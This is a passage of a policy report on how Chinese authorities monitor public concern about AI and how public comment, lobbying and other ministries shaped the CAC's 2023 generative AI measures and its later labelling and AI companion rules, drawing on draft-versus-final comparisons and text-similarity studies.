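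Contractors claim that DeepSeek's models have made monitoring more effective, but they have a commercial interest in saying so. Ohlberg found that companies are using language models to automate more of the work, including writing comments, but that most systems still depend on human operators.

### Petitions, hotlines and confidential reports

People can also complain to the state directly by petitioning, writing to a mayor's mailbox, or calling 12345, the number for city government hotlines. People's Daily Online runs a national message board where people write to local leaders. These channels give officials a specific request from a specific person, which viral posts often don't provide.

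But a complaint caused by AI may not look like one. ChinaTalk's *China on AI Job Loss* reports that when users of Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, discussed a dismissal that an employer had blamed on AI, many saw it as a familiar trick for avoiding severance pay. If the worker had called 12345, the operator might well have logged a dispute about severance. A city could receive hundreds of these calls without knowing that AI was behind them. If someone called because they were worried about humans losing control of AI, the call would clearly be about AI, but a city hotline couldn't do anything about it.

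Journalists report to the leadership too. Xinhua writes classified assessments for leaders, known as internal references, alongside its public news. Maria Repnikova, a scholar of Chinese political communication, interviewed 120 journalists, officials and experts for a book on the media. Many investigative journalists play a surprisingly active part in giving the Party-state feedback and constructive criticism, according to a Sinica Podcast episode about the book.

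State newspapers also sometimes raise concerns in public. In June 2026 the Workers' Daily, the official trade union paper, warned that AI could displace 70 million jobs and urged regulators to protect workers (Stanciuc 2026, *China's Workers' Daily calls for AI labour protections*).

Official surveys and statistics are the last major input. The State Council's employment plan for 2026 to 2030 orders the state to track how AI creates and destroys jobs, according to The Next Web's *China's new five-year plan makes tracking AI's hit to jobs*. The state followed up in October 2026 with guidelines on AI and employment that also cover monitoring and responding to risks, according to Global Times' *China issues guidelines to boost AI-driven job creation, mitigate employment displacement risks* (2026). This tracking could help officials judge whether workers' fears are justified, but it doesn't measure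 how afraid workers are.

Official trackers may also undercount AI layoffs if companies disguise them as ordinary turnover. Beijing wants firms to adopt AI quickly without visible mass layoffs, so some are cutting staff quietly, according to The Manila Times' *China Inc deploys 'quiet' layoffs as Beijing promotes AI adoption* (2026).

### Popular topics get both censorship and answers

Chinese media regulators closely study social media when they decide what journalists may report. The more popular an issue is online, the more likely they are to restrict coverage of it, and the faster the policy response tends to be, Repnikova writes in *China's 'responsive' authoritarianism*.

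Repnikova's example is the Beijing floods of 2012, which killed many people and caused outrage on Weibo. The authorities banned the media from investigating the disaster, but used them to respond to complaints about infrastructure and explain the rescue efforts. Officials had evidently heard the public, but most of the response she describes was communication rather than repairs.

*Managing Digital Contention in China* describes a similar pattern in the 20 biggest public opinion incidents of 2016. People's Daily covered them in ways meant to calm people and discourage them from mobilising, while censorship continued in the background.

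If AI follows the same pattern, a sudden wave of censorship about AI layoffs would be poor evidence that officials were ignoring the issue. It might mean they were about to respond. But the pattern comes from the years before ChatGPT, and Repnikova warned that the balance would become harder to keep if the desire for control outweighed the desire to engage with the public.

### Why officials may misread the public

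Officials can often still read posts that censors delete, because software that collects posts within minutes can save them first. They lose more information when deletion cuts off the reaction to a post. Nobody can share a deleted post, argue with it or add a similar story, so officials never learn how many people would have agreed.

Censorship can make it hard to establish what happened. Sheehan heard that taxi drivers in Wuhan had organised a kind of strike against robotaxis in 2024, but found no trace of it online and couldn't tell whether it was a rumour or censors had removed the evidence.

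People also censor themselves. Nobody knows how many worries about AI go unposted, but workers have practical reasons to keep quiet. The Zhihu users thought most dismissed employees would avoid arbitration, partly because a record of it might put off future employers. The same fear could easily stop someone from criticising a former boss online.

Local governments would rather keep bad news from Beijing, and monitoring software helps them find it before Beijing does. A city government that is proud of its robotaxis or its new AI industry has little reason to report that residents hate them. The central government can partly get around this through its own channels, such as Xinhua's internal reports. The 2025 guidelines might also help, since they direct county governments to use the same language models as the level above, but it is unclear whether higher officials would then see the counties'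 data.

Monitoring also gives most weight to the most prominent users. Blake Miller of the London School of Economics told ChinaFile that officials with limited resources concentrate on people whose posts get shared a lot. That makes sense for controlling a discussion, but it's a bad way to find out what the country thinks, because it misses people like a warehouse worker who fears robots but never posts about it.

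The state's own fake accounts may also make public opinion harder to measure. Lanzhou's traffic police, for example, wanted software that would bury negative posts by automatically replying to and upvoting other content. With so many agencies buying their own systems, some are probably mistaking other agencies' automated activity for public opinion.

Self-censorship and local cover-ups make the public look calmer than it is, while the focus on viral posts can make a small dispute seem to reflect national opinion. Leaders could therefore underestimate or overestimate public fear of AI, and they may have trouble telling which.

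### Calming the public instead of changing the policy

A system for detecting dangerous public moods is also suited to managing them. State media articles from 2026 on AI and jobs illustrate this.

The Science and Technology Daily's article on keeping technological anxiety "controllable" discussed the craze in China for OpenClaw, an AI tool, and treated it as a sign of a widespread fear of being left behind. The article mainly advised AI companies to stop overhyping their products and ignoring security risks, and platforms to stop pushing posts claiming that anyone who doesn't use AI will fall behind. Sheehan translates the reasoning as "societal sentiment need to be buffered".

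In March, a People's Daily commentary denied that AI was stealing livelihoods. It listed education measures from the new five-year plan, such as lifelong learning, as a safety net for workers. Sheehan points out that none of these measures would give workers money.

*把握产业变革下的三重就业机遇* ("Seizing Three Job Opportunities Amid Industrial Change," 2026), a commentary on the state-run news site Huanqiu, acknowledges that people naturally feel anxious when AI handles customer service and robots work in factories, but says it is more important to look for new opportunities. As evidence of these opportunities, it cites more than 12 million new urban jobs a year and 3.5 openings for every qualified AI specialist. These figures are more encouraging for AI specialists than for customer service workers, who can't quickly retrain as specialists.

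The articles are good evidence that the state had heard people's anxiety about AI, since the writers describe it frankly. No monitoring report that might have prompted the articles is public, so they don't show that one did. They also don't show that officials had decided to offer nothing else. The Workers' Daily was calling for real protections within a few months, and the State Council's guidelines followed in October. Guidance can give ministries time to work out a policy, or make the policy seem less urgent.

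Guidance also affects what officials hear afterwards. If platforms obey and stop promoting posts about being left behind, monitoring software will find fewer of them. The next monthly report would then show less anxiety about AI, whether or not people felt less anxious.

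## What did public comment change in the 2023 generative AI rules?

Public comment lets people give a regulator their views on a particular text directly, rather than having them picked up by monitoring software. Its clearest test in Chinese AI policy is the Interim Measures, the 2023 rules on generative AI services. The CAC invited comments on a strict draft, then softened it considerably.

The draft came out on 11 April 2023, just over four months after ChatGPT's release, and comments closed on 10 May. According to the official order that issued the rules, dated 10 July, a CAC executive meeting approved them on 23 May, 13 days after comments closed, and six other agencies agreed to them. The CAC published the final text on 13 July, and it took effect on 15 August. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) called this an "unusually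 quick turnaround". The order doesn't show when the other agencies agreed or whether the text changed after the May meeting, so it is unclear how much of the rewriting happened in those 13 days.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, 2023) invited individuals and companies to comment through the usual channels: a Ministry of Justice website, email and post. The state press advertised the process, for instance in *Public views sought on new AI draft rules* (Cao, 2023). As usual, the CAC did not publish the comments or say how many it had received. The official questions and answers on the final text don't mention them. The only way to look for the influence of comments is to compare the draft with the final text and check the differences against what critics had said in public.

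### What changed between the draft and the final text

The table compares the main provisions. It uses the English text of the draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), from AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. It also uses the law firm Han Kun's comparison of the two Chinese versions.

| Subject | Draft (April 2023) | Final text (July 2023) |
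|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing and using generative AI products to serve the public in China (Art. 2) | Services to the public in China; organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public are exempt (Art. 2) |
| Liability for output | Provider is responsible as the producer of what its product generates (Art. 5) | Provider is responsible as a producer of online content, and must sign an agreement with registered users on each side's rights and duties (Art. 9) |
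| Accuracy of output | Output must be true and accurate (Art. 4) | Provider must take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability (Art. 4) |
| Training data | Provider must ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse (Art. 7) | Provider must take effective measures to improve these qualities (Art. 7) |
| Prohibited output | Provider must prevent a repeat within three months, by retraining the model or similar methods (Art. 15) | Provider must promptly stop and remove it, fix the problem and report it to the authorities, with no deadline for retraining (Art. 14) |
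| Security assessment | Every public service, before launch (Art. 6) | Only services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people (Art. 17) |
| User identity | Users must give their real identity (Art. 9) | No such requirement |
| Promoting development | One article of general support (Art. 3) | Equal weight for development and security, plus two articles on innovation, chips, computing power and public data (Arts. 3, 5 and 6) |
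| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious cases that other laws don't cover (Art. 20) | No fine of its own (Art. 21) |
| Issuing agencies | One | Seven |
| Title | Measures | Interim Measures |

The exemption for research may be a smaller change than it looks. In AGORA's translation, the draft covers all research and development of generative AI products. Sun and Zeng (2023), in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, argue that this misreads the Chinese, and that the draft covered only work aimed at serving the public. If they are right, the exemption mainly cleared up an ambiguity. That was still useful to companies, because Sun and Zeng had asked whether the draft would cover a model that a single company licensed for use by its own staff, and the final text clearly doesn't.

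Providers also kept much of their liability. In a Huanqiu discussion of the final text, Li Aijun compared Article 14 to a "safe harbour", because a provider that removes illegal content, fixes the problem and reports it stays within the law. But Article 9 still makes the provider responsible as a content producer and contains no explicit exemption for prompt removal.

Dropping the identity check is another doubtful concession. In *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, Jia and Wang (2023) concluded on the day of publication that people could now technically use chatbots anonymously. However, the deepfake rules, which also cover AI-generated text, still required real names.

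Library of Congress' *China* notes that the final text dropped the draft's sentence making providers responsible for the legality of their training data's sources. However, Article 7 of the final text still requires providers to use data and base models from lawful sources.

The security assessment also remained. Lawyers at Han Kun described the assessment and the duty to file details of algorithms with the CAC as the core regulatory requirements for generative AI services. On 31 July, two weeks before the new rules took effect, a leading app store said it was removing nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services because they lacked licences required by the deepfake rules.

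The CAC gave way mostly on requirements that companies would struggle to meet technically, and it hardly loosened the limits on what chatbots may say about the Party. The final text was in some ways stricter on politics than the draft. Both versions required AI output to reflect "core socialist values" and banned content that incited subversion or separatism. The final version dropped a vague ban on content that might disturb the economic or social order, but it added bans on content that harmed national security and interests, damaged the national image or undermined social stability. It also required the CAC to have foreign services blocked if they broke Chinese rules.

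### Why the accuracy rule could not work

The draft required all generative AI output to be "true and accurate". Critics called this unworkable. Brussee gives the example of a drawing of a dragon, which is false in that dragons don't exist, but is also a faithful picture of a creature from folklore. Whether the drawing deceives anyone depends on what the user does with it, which the company running the image generator can't know in advance.

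In *Highlights of the Draft Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the Han Kun lawyers Duan, Cai and Zou (2023) pointed out that large language models sometimes produced "confident nonsense", and that this seemed unavoidable with the technology of the time. Companies could reduce these errors but couldn't promise to eliminate them. Nor could they guarantee that all their training data was true, since they collected much of it from the open internet and couldn't check all of it.

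To meet the three-month deadline, engineers would have had to find out why a model had produced a banned answer and correct the fault through training. Duan and colleagues doubted that they could do this reliably.

The final text solved most of these problems by requiring providers to take effective measures to make their chatbots more accurate. Under the draft, a company broke the rules if its chatbot said something false. Regulators can still decide that a company's measures are inadequate, but it is now possible to comply.

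### Who asked for the changes?

The critics whose views are public were mostly scholars and lawyers. Brussee reports that Chinese experts published several critical articles and submitted them to the CAC. One of these, a list of five suggestions, appeared on 24 April, less than two weeks after the draft. The state-run China Daily also printed the views of three experts in *Experts' take on AI service management* (2023), two days before comments closed, so criticising the draft was evidently not taboo.

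The closest match between a suggestion and a change concerns the security assessment. The draft required an assessment for every public generative AI service because it assumed they could all influence public opinion or mobilise people. Sun and Zeng's June article describes a proposal by seven Chinese scholars to assess only the services that could do so, and Article 17 of the final text contains the same limit.

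Duan and colleagues got much of what they wanted as well. The final text relaxed the duties on output and training data and removed the three-month deadline. It did less to address their doubts about holding providers responsible for everything users might get a model to produce. They also warned that a ban on training data that infringed intellectual property would cause disputes, because models learn from large amounts of copyrighted work. The final text kept the ban but reworded it. Their commentary is dated 11 May, one day after the deadline for comments, so it shows what lawyers were saying rather than what the CAC received.

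Two lawyers at another firm, Zhong Lun, had complained that the draft put nearly all the duties on providers and none on users. Cai and Zhu (2023) note in *Comparative analysis of the 'Interim Administrative Provisions on the Generative Artificial Intelligence'* that the final text requires providers to sign service agreements with registered users, which could shift some of the risk. It also applies the content rules to both users and providers.

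When the draft came out, Zheng Ning, a law scholar at the Communication University of China, told China Daily that the rules also needed to promote industrial development. The final version added two articles on this, though many others had wanted them too.

In *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, Sun and Zeng say that several changes appear to reflect feedback from industry and legal experts. They name Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime, YITU, Megvii and CloudWalk, along with research institutes linked to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. They don't say which company asked for which change.

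Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) go further in *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released*, stating that the CAC substantially revised the draft in response to public feedback. They presumably inferred this from the text, since the comments are secret. The inference is reasonable, but so many critics objected to the same few provisions that nobody can tell whose objection mattered. CAC staff may also have realised that the accuracy rule was impossible to enforce.

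### What ordinary users gained and lost

No change can be traced to an ordinary citizen. Many people may have written to the CAC about privacy, fraud or their jobs, but there is no public record of what they wrote. Neither the draft nor the final rules deal with job losses or humans losing control of AI.

Public concern is easier to see in the draft than in the revision. Sun and Zeng connect the draft to data leaks, fraud and privacy breaches in China, and to Chinese media's wide coverage of people abroad who killed themselves after talking to chatbots. Public worry about these incidents may have helped produce the strict rules that companies and scholars then persuaded the CAC to relax.

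Users did gain some protections between the two versions:

- Providers may not collect unnecessary personal information, and must handle requests from people who want to see, copy or add to their data, as well as the requests to correct or delete it that the draft already covered (Art. 11).
- Providers must make it easy to complain, publish how they handle complaints and how long this takes, and tell people the outcome (Art. 15).
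- Providers must take measures against discrimination based on health, in addition to the grounds already in the draft (Art. 4).

The complaints article is probably the most useful of these, because the draft had only required providers to have some mechanism for handling complaints. The privacy provisions added less, since China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 already gave people similar rights. Drafters could have added them to match that law, without any public request.

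Users also lost protections. The April draft banned providers from profiling users based on what they typed, and from sharing those inputs unless another law allowed it. The final text dropped the ban on profiling and forbids only illegal sharing. Duan, Cai and Jin note that this leaves companies more room to use people's inputs to improve their models. The draft also required providers to prevent all users from becoming addicted to or overly reliant on AI-generated content, whereas the final text protects only minors.

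Dropping the identity check could have helped users by giving them more privacy and providers by saving them work. Overall, though, the revision helped providers more than it helped users.

### Why did the CAC back down?

By Brussee's measure, the generative AI rules became the second most heavily amended document in the CAC's history. Few people expected this. Brussee notes that Stanford University's DigiChina project had asked ten specialists about the draft in April, and none explicitly raised the possibility of a major overhaul. Earlier research gave them good reason not to expect one, since it had portrayed the CAC as powerful and devoted to security and had found that Chinese agencies changed little after publishing a draft. Sun and Zeng expected the CAC to refine the text after the comment period, but did not predict how much it would change.

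Public comment is one explanation, and it fits the details well. The provisions that critics attacked most were among those the CAC softened, and the new security assessment rule closely follows a published proposal. The timing is also possible, since some criticism was public by late April and the CAC could read comments as they arrived. But the CAC approved a text on 23 May, 13 days after the comment deadline, which is a short time to collect, weigh and act on comments from a whole country. If that text was close to the final one, officials had probably started rewriting before the last comments came in.

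Private lobbying could have produced the same changes. Brussee points out that closed-door negotiations may continue while a draft is open for comment. When China was drafting its earlier e-commerce law, internet companies sent reports directly to the leadership, won its support and got some of their practices written into the draft. A company that wanted the three-month deadline removed would presumably have asked both privately and in a formal comment, so readers can't tell from the final text which request worked.

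Much of the new language on development probably came from other ministries. The CAC published the draft alone but issued the final version with six other agencies, including the NDRC and the ministries for science and industry. Articles 5 and 6 support Chinese chips, provide for more public training data and encourage companies to share computing power. Economic and technology ministries handle these matters, which go well beyond what lawyers needed to make the draft workable. Article 16 also gives the other agencies a role in supervising generative AI. They may have demanded these changes in return for their agreement, although no account of the negotiations is public.

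The ministries could also have passed on companies' views. By June 2023, a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had introduced industry standards for assessing generative AI products. Sun and Zeng report that more than 40 organisations, including Baidu, SenseTime and Xiaomi, helped draft them. These companies therefore had government contacts outside the CAC.

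The last explanation is that the leadership wanted China to catch up with the United States. On 28 April, in the middle of the comment period, the Politburo called for attention to developing general-purpose AI, creating an environment for innovation and preventing risks. The official Q&A attributes this instruction to Xi and lists it as the first reason for the rules. Officials would probably have credited Xi in any case, so this proves little by itself. The timing is better evidence, because the CAC published its draft before the meeting and approved the measures less than four weeks after it.

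American restrictions on advanced chips had also raised the stakes. Brussee suggests that companies could have used the CAC's concern for security to their advantage by arguing that falling behind the United States was as dangerous as uncontrolled chatbots. *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* (川島, 2025), a Japanese study of the rules, describes the final text as a sudden turn towards technological innovation. Premier Li Qiang met internet companies and encouraged them on 12 July, the day before publication, which was too late to have influenced the text but fits the same shift in policy.

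These explanations are compatible, and the most likely account combines them. The leadership's new priority explains why the CAC was willing to retreat, and the involvement of other ministries explains the articles on industrial policy. Comments and lobbying probably helped the CAC identify the provisions companies couldn't obey. If so, the same comments might have achieved much less a year or two earlier, when China's leaders were more confident about the country's position in AI.

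The word "interim" in the title also made the retreat easier to reverse. Brussee reads it as a sign that the CAC might change its approach as the technology developed. A standards committee under the CAC soon drafted detailed requirements for how companies should train their models and test them for weaknesses. The CAC no longer demanded perfect accuracy, but it could still use these standards to define how much effort was enough.

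## When does public comment change a Chinese rule, and whose comments count?

The CAC rewrote its generative AI rules so heavily that they might be an exception. To find out, Brussee collected the rules and other formal documents that the CAC drafted between 2014 and 2023, along with any drafts it published for comment. Of the 33 drafts and 49 final documents, eight drafts had not yet become final, which left 25 pairs to compare.

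Because the CAC keeps the comments secret, Brussee couldn't trace individual suggestions into a rule. Brussee instead measured how much the wording changed and which kinds of document changed most.

### Measuring how much a text changed

Brussee compared texts using two common measures, Jaccard and cosine similarity. Both run from 0, when two texts share no words, to 1, when their words match.

Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words that appear in both texts, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Suppose a draft reads "Providers must guarantee accurate answers" and the final text reads "Providers must try to give accurate answers". The two sentences contain eight distinct words in total and share four of them (providers, must, accurate, answers), so their Jaccard similarity is 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5.

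Cosine similarity also considers how often each word appears. It turns each text into a list of word counts, multiplies the two counts for each word, and adds up the results. It then divides this total by the lengths of both lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared counts. In the example every word appears once, so the total is 4 and the lengths are √5 and √7. The cosine similarity is 4 ÷ √35, or about 0.68. Frequent words dominate this measure, while Jaccard similarity is more sensitive to concepts being added or removed.

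Neither measure accounts for meaning. If "Providers must share user data" became "Providers must not share user data", the rule would mean the opposite, but the Jaccard similarity would be 0.83 and the cosine similarity 0.91. A drafter could also reword a whole article without changing anything a company has to do. The scores therefore measure how much the wording changed, and a low score does not show whether a rule became softer or stricter.

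### Which drafts the CAC rewrote most

Brussee tested four expectations drawn mostly from earlier research.

| Expectation | Result |
|---|---|
| Documents change more where the CAC has weaker policy preferences | Supported: median Jaccard similarity of 0.53 for weak preferences and 0.78 for strong ones |
| Documents change more on socially contentious topics | No clear difference |
| The number of agencies issuing a document has little effect | More agencies went with more change: r = −0.25 (Jaccard) and −0.38 (cosine) |
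| Documents change more when the technology or type of rule is new | No clear difference |

The result on policy preferences, meaning how firmly the CAC had settled what it wanted before consulting anyone, is the most striking. Where preferences were weak, the draft and the final text typically had only about half their distinct words in common. Where they were strong, the figure was nearly four fifths. (One of the paper's headings states the reverse, evidently by mistake.)

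But Brussee had no direct evidence of what the CAC wanted, and inferred its preferences from the topic of each rule. The weak-preference category contains only consumer protection, such as rules on which personal data an app may collect. The strong-preference category covers censorship, the security of critical infrastructure and the CAC's own procedures, and AI and data exports fall in between. So the study shows only that the CAC rewrote consumer protection rules more than security rules. Weak preferences are a likely reason, but there are others. For example, China had settled most of its procedures for controlling online content well over a decade earlier, so drafts on that subject probably had fewer problems to fix.

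The result on social contention matters most for public influence, but it is the least reliable. Brussee had to assume which topics people argued about, and chose consumer protection, AI and online content. Drafts on these topics changed about as much as the rest. But among them, the CAC changed personal data rules a lot and content rules very little. Brussee suggests that the CAC may listen when people are angry with companies but not when they are angry with the state. That is plausible, but the CAC also has weak preferences on personal data and strong ones on content. The same pattern would therefore appear if public anger made no difference. Nobody measured how angry people were about any of the 25 drafts, so the study gives little reason to conclude that public concern doesn't matter.

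The link with the number of agencies is weaker than it looks. The letter r stands for a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Here a negative value means that documents with more issuing agencies had less similar drafts and final texts. Whether a correlation could easily be chance depends on its size and on the number of pairs, n:

t = r × √(n − 2) ÷ √(1 − r²)

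With 25 pairs, this gives t = −1.24 for the Jaccard result and −1.97 for the cosine result. If there were no real relationship, chance would produce a correlation at least as strong as the Jaccard one about 23% of the time, and one at least as strong as the cosine one about 6% of the time. Neither result is statistically significant at the conventional 5% threshold, which here requires a t below −2.07 or above 2.07.

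Brussee found a much stronger relationship between the number of issuing agencies and the amount of change after removing one document, the Cybersecurity Review Measures of 2022, which had 13 issuing agencies but barely changed. Its close connection to national security may explain why it changed so little, but removing the biggest exception to a pattern always makes the pattern look stronger. The generative AI rules fit the pattern, since they were heavily amended and had the second-highest number of agencies. However, they also prompted the study, so they can't count as independent support for it.

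Brussee acknowledges that 25 pairs are too few to establish causes, and that some changes may have come from private negotiations during the comment period. The measure also stops at the final text, so it doesn't capture rules that are relaxed later. For example, in 2022 the CAC issued strict rules on sending data abroad, which overwhelmed its local offices. They granted only a handful of licences in the first year or two. In 2024 the CAC reversed many of the requirements, which gave companies that had complained much of what they wanted, but only after the rules had failed in practice.

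### What agencies tell the people who comment

Some Chinese government bodies disclose more about the comments they receive than the CAC does. Xie found 2,657 public comments on 189 drafts on the Ministry of Commerce's website between 2002 and 2016, an average of 14 per draft. Guangzhou posted 9,098 comments on 137 drafts between 2010 and 2016, about 66 per draft. In 2019 the Ministry of Transport announced that it had received 221 comments on safety rules for river traffic and planned to adopt 53 of them.

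The legislature also publicises cases where it took an ordinary person's advice. China Daily's *Offices boost participation of public in shaping laws* (2025) describes Liu Ersheng, a 71-year-old in Shanghai who visited a local office that passes suggestions to the NPCSC. Liu wanted bigger discounts for young people at science museums, and the NPCSC adopted the idea when it revised a law on popularising science. State media have an obvious reason to pick success stories, and cheaper museum tickets are fairly easy to grant.

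Most central ministries reveal much less. Balla and colleagues checked the websites of 26 ministries and 32 local governments in 2020. Only 16 of the 58 published both the comments they received and their responses, and only two of those were central bodies, the Ministry of Transport and the central bank. The NDRC and the ministries for industry, science and human resources, which all now deal with AI, did not publish both. The audit did not cover the CAC.

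Balla and colleagues found 1,233 consultations from 2004 to 2020 at the 16 more open organisations, which had publicly answered the comments in 49% of them. When the organisations took a position, they agreed with all or most of the comments 72% of the time. But local governments agreed with only 40% of the 594 individual comments on which they took a position, disagreed with 49% and partly accepted the rest. The researchers think these results may be a ceiling for the country, since the organisations were unusually open. The study did not compare the replies with the final texts, so an agency that said it agreed may still have left the draft unchanged.

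More than half of the consultations with known totals drew seven comments or fewer, 96 drew none, and only four drew more than 1,000. The central ministries took an average of 42 days longer to reply than local governments, wrote shorter replies and were less likely to agree.

Agencies were more likely to reject comments requesting changes to specific provisions. Critical comments got longer answers with more explanation, but less agreement. Commenters who mentioned their expertise or experience did no better than others. Those who named an organisation got longer replies but no more agreement, so there is no sign here that local governments simply defer to institutions. However, only 11% of comments gave an affiliation, and individuals and companies probably ask for different things.

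Public comment has become routine. Balla and Xie (2023), in *The durability of governance reform*, audited ministries and provinces in 2014 and again in 2021 and found that they regularly published drafts throughout. Balla and Xie did not think this showed that the practice offered more than "a veneer of transparency". According to Brussee, officials complain that they get few comments and that many are poor. Brussee suggests longer comment periods, better publicity and a public account of how the CAC used the comments it received.

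### The people who have to carry out the rule

The best evidence that comments can change national policy comes from health care. In 2008 the government published a plan for health reform and collected 27,899 comments through the NDRC's website. Kornreich (2019), in *Authoritarian responsiveness*, compared a random 2% of them, roughly 560 comments, with the revised plan. The government was more likely to change a provision when more commenters asked for a change. This held after Kornreich accounted for media coverage and for what the agencies already wanted. Brussee could not make such adjustments for the CAC without the comments themselves.

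The government responded more to the people who would have to carry out the reform on the ground than to other groups. Kornreich attributes this to officials' wish for a smooth rollout. Earlier research, discussed in The Regulatory Review's *Citizen Feedback in Chinese Policymaking* (2013), found that most of the comments drew on professional experience or research.

The people who implement AI rules mostly work at technology companies. If engineers can't build what a rule requires, the rule fails and the regulator looks foolish. Someone who fears being replaced by a chatbot may have just as strong a case, but officials can implement the rule without that person's help. So even if the health reform result is good news for public comment in general, companies could still get most of the benefit when the rules concern AI.

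It may also have depended on disagreement within the government. Kornreich's dissertation, *The politics of consultative authoritarianism*, compares the health reform with an education reform of 2010. It argues that when agencies are in fierce conflict, the weaker ones try to widen the consultation, which brings in experts with a range of views, and that when agencies agree, they tend to recruit like-minded advisers and restrict debate. This is a reason to take Brussee's finding on the number of agencies more seriously than its statistics alone justify, although the number of signatures on a document is a crude measure of conflict.

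Deng and Liu (2017) found a similar contrast between two internet laws, as Brussee recounts. On the Cybersecurity Law, the leadership treated the basic principles as non-negotiable, and the CAC dismissed conflicting demands from other agencies. On the E-Commerce Law, the leadership sided with the internet companies that had lobbied it directly. If drafts change little once they are public, as Deng and Liu argued, people who can reach the drafters earlier have more influence, and ordinary citizens usually can't.

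Companies can even influence the concepts behind a rule. Business lobbying produced the term "deep synthesis", which the CAC's deepfake rules use for the technology they regulate. Teets argues that consultation through such exclusive channels is less effective because it gives policymakers only the views of elites. The E-Commerce Law may soon provide another test. In July 2026 two agencies invited comments on an amendment that would revise platforms' liability, according to *China Seeks Public Feedback on Draft Amendment to E-commerce Law* (People's Government of Hunan Province, 2026).

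### The labelling rules barely changed

Brussee's data end in 2023, so later AI rules offer a rough check on the patterns. In September 2024 the CAC published draft rules on labelling AI-generated content, with comments open until 14 October (Xinhua, *China proposes new regulation on labeling AI-generated content*, 2024). The CAC and three other agencies issued the final version in March 2025, and it took effect that September. Providers must add visible labels and hidden ones in the file's data (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

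Trivium China's *CAC finalizes AI labeling rules* (2025) concluded that "very little has changed from the original draft". Neither companies nor users seem to have gained much from the comment period.

One possible reason is that the CAC knew what it wanted. Yu Yonghe, who heads one of its technical bureaus, later described labelling as a way to establish what content is AI-generated, who generated it and where it came from (Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*). This is close to the CAC's traditional work controlling online content. Another is that companies could mostly do what the draft asked. Adding a label is much easier than guaranteeing that every answer is true, and Norton Rose Fulbright notes that the CAC published a draft technical standard for labelling alongside the rules. Companies may have raised any objections while that standard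 was being prepared, before either draft became public.

Separate rules on AI ethics reviews, which the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued in spring 2026, also stayed largely as drafted. One of the few changes made them stricter by removing the phrase "where conditions permit" from the requirement that universities, research institutes and companies set up ethics committees. If the number of issuing institutions were a good guide to how much a rule changes, these rules should have changed a lot. However, they are not a direct test of Brussee's finding because the CAC didn't lead them.

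### The AI companion rules became softer for companies and stricter on children

The CAC changed much more in its rules on AI companions, chatbots that imitate a human personality and form an emotional relationship with the user. The draft it published on 27 December 2025 set off "heated discussion" among Chinese AI specialists and independent media, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. The comment period closed on 25 January 2026 (Digital Policy Alert). On 10 April the CAC issued the final rules jointly with the NDRC, the industry and public security ministries, and the market regulator.

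The table compares the main provisions of the draft and the final text. For the draft, it uses Singer and Sheehan's *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (2026) and the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). For the final text, it uses Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) and *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, from the consultancy Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China.

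| Subject | Draft | Final text | Whom the change favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Human-like AI that interacts emotionally with users, which could include most chatbots | Only services with continuous emotional interaction, leaving out customer service, work assistants and educational tools (Art. 2) | Companies |
| Training on users' conversations | Each user must consent | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information (Art. 16) | Companies |
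| User mentions self-harm | A human must take over the conversation | Provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact (Art. 13) | Mainly companies |
| Minors | Companions allowed with a guardian's permission | No virtual partners or family members for any minor; parental consent for other such services under 14 (Art. 14) | Parents who wanted tighter limits |
| Settings for minors | One "minor mode" | Different modes for different ages (Art. 14) | Parents and children |
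| User numbers that trigger a safety assessment | 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users | The same | Nobody |

The concession on consent for training data was probably the most valuable. Almost all AI companies train their models on conversations with users. Existing standards allowed this unless the user opted out, while the draft would have required each user to opt in. Singer and Sheehan predicted in February that the CAC would soften or remove this requirement, and Concordia AI had also expected it to drop demands that were hard to meet at scale. Since the surprise of 2023, observers have apparently learned to expect the CAC to weaken its more ambitious AI drafts before finalizing them.

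The change on self-harm spared companies from keeping staff ready to join conversations at any moment, but it may not have hurt users. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum had warned that a stranger suddenly appearing in what seemed a private conversation could make a crisis worse.

Experts had a less obvious effect on the scope of the rules. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps draft AI standards, proposed a technical test for "emotional interaction". A conversation would count if it met two of three conditions: the AI actively recognised the user's emotions, those emotions affected its answers, and it wrote in a structured, empathetic style. The final rules instead narrow the scope with the word "continuous" and a list of exempt services. Hong's test could still be included in the technical standard that will accompany the rules, where it would greatly affect companies but attract little public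 attention.

The NDRC co-signed two of the CAC's three sets of AI rules since 2023. Those two became much easier for companies, while the labelling rules, which it did not sign, barely changed. One possible explanation is that the NDRC argued for industry in the final negotiations. Another is that it signs only the rules that affect the economy most, which are also the ones companies lobby hardest to change. Three cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

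The companion rules still led Alibaba and ByteDance to disable persona features in their chatbots when the rules took effect in July, according to Caixin's *China's First AI Companion Rules to Curb Addiction, Protect Minors* (2026). Just Security reports that some parents who had worried about small children using AI companions were relieved.

Parents are the ordinary citizens most likely to have influenced an AI rule through public comment. The CAC strengthened child protection between the draft and the final text, even as it made concessions to companies on most other points, and companies had no obvious reason to ask for stricter child protection. But China already limited how long minors could play video games and barred them from using phones at school, and Chinese policy specialists had been discussing the suicide of an American teenager who was attached to a chatbot. Parents who asked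 for stricter limits would have been asking for something the government already favoured, so even many such comments would not show whether the CAC listens to citizens who disagree with it.

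## What can people's congress deputies and political advisers do about AI?

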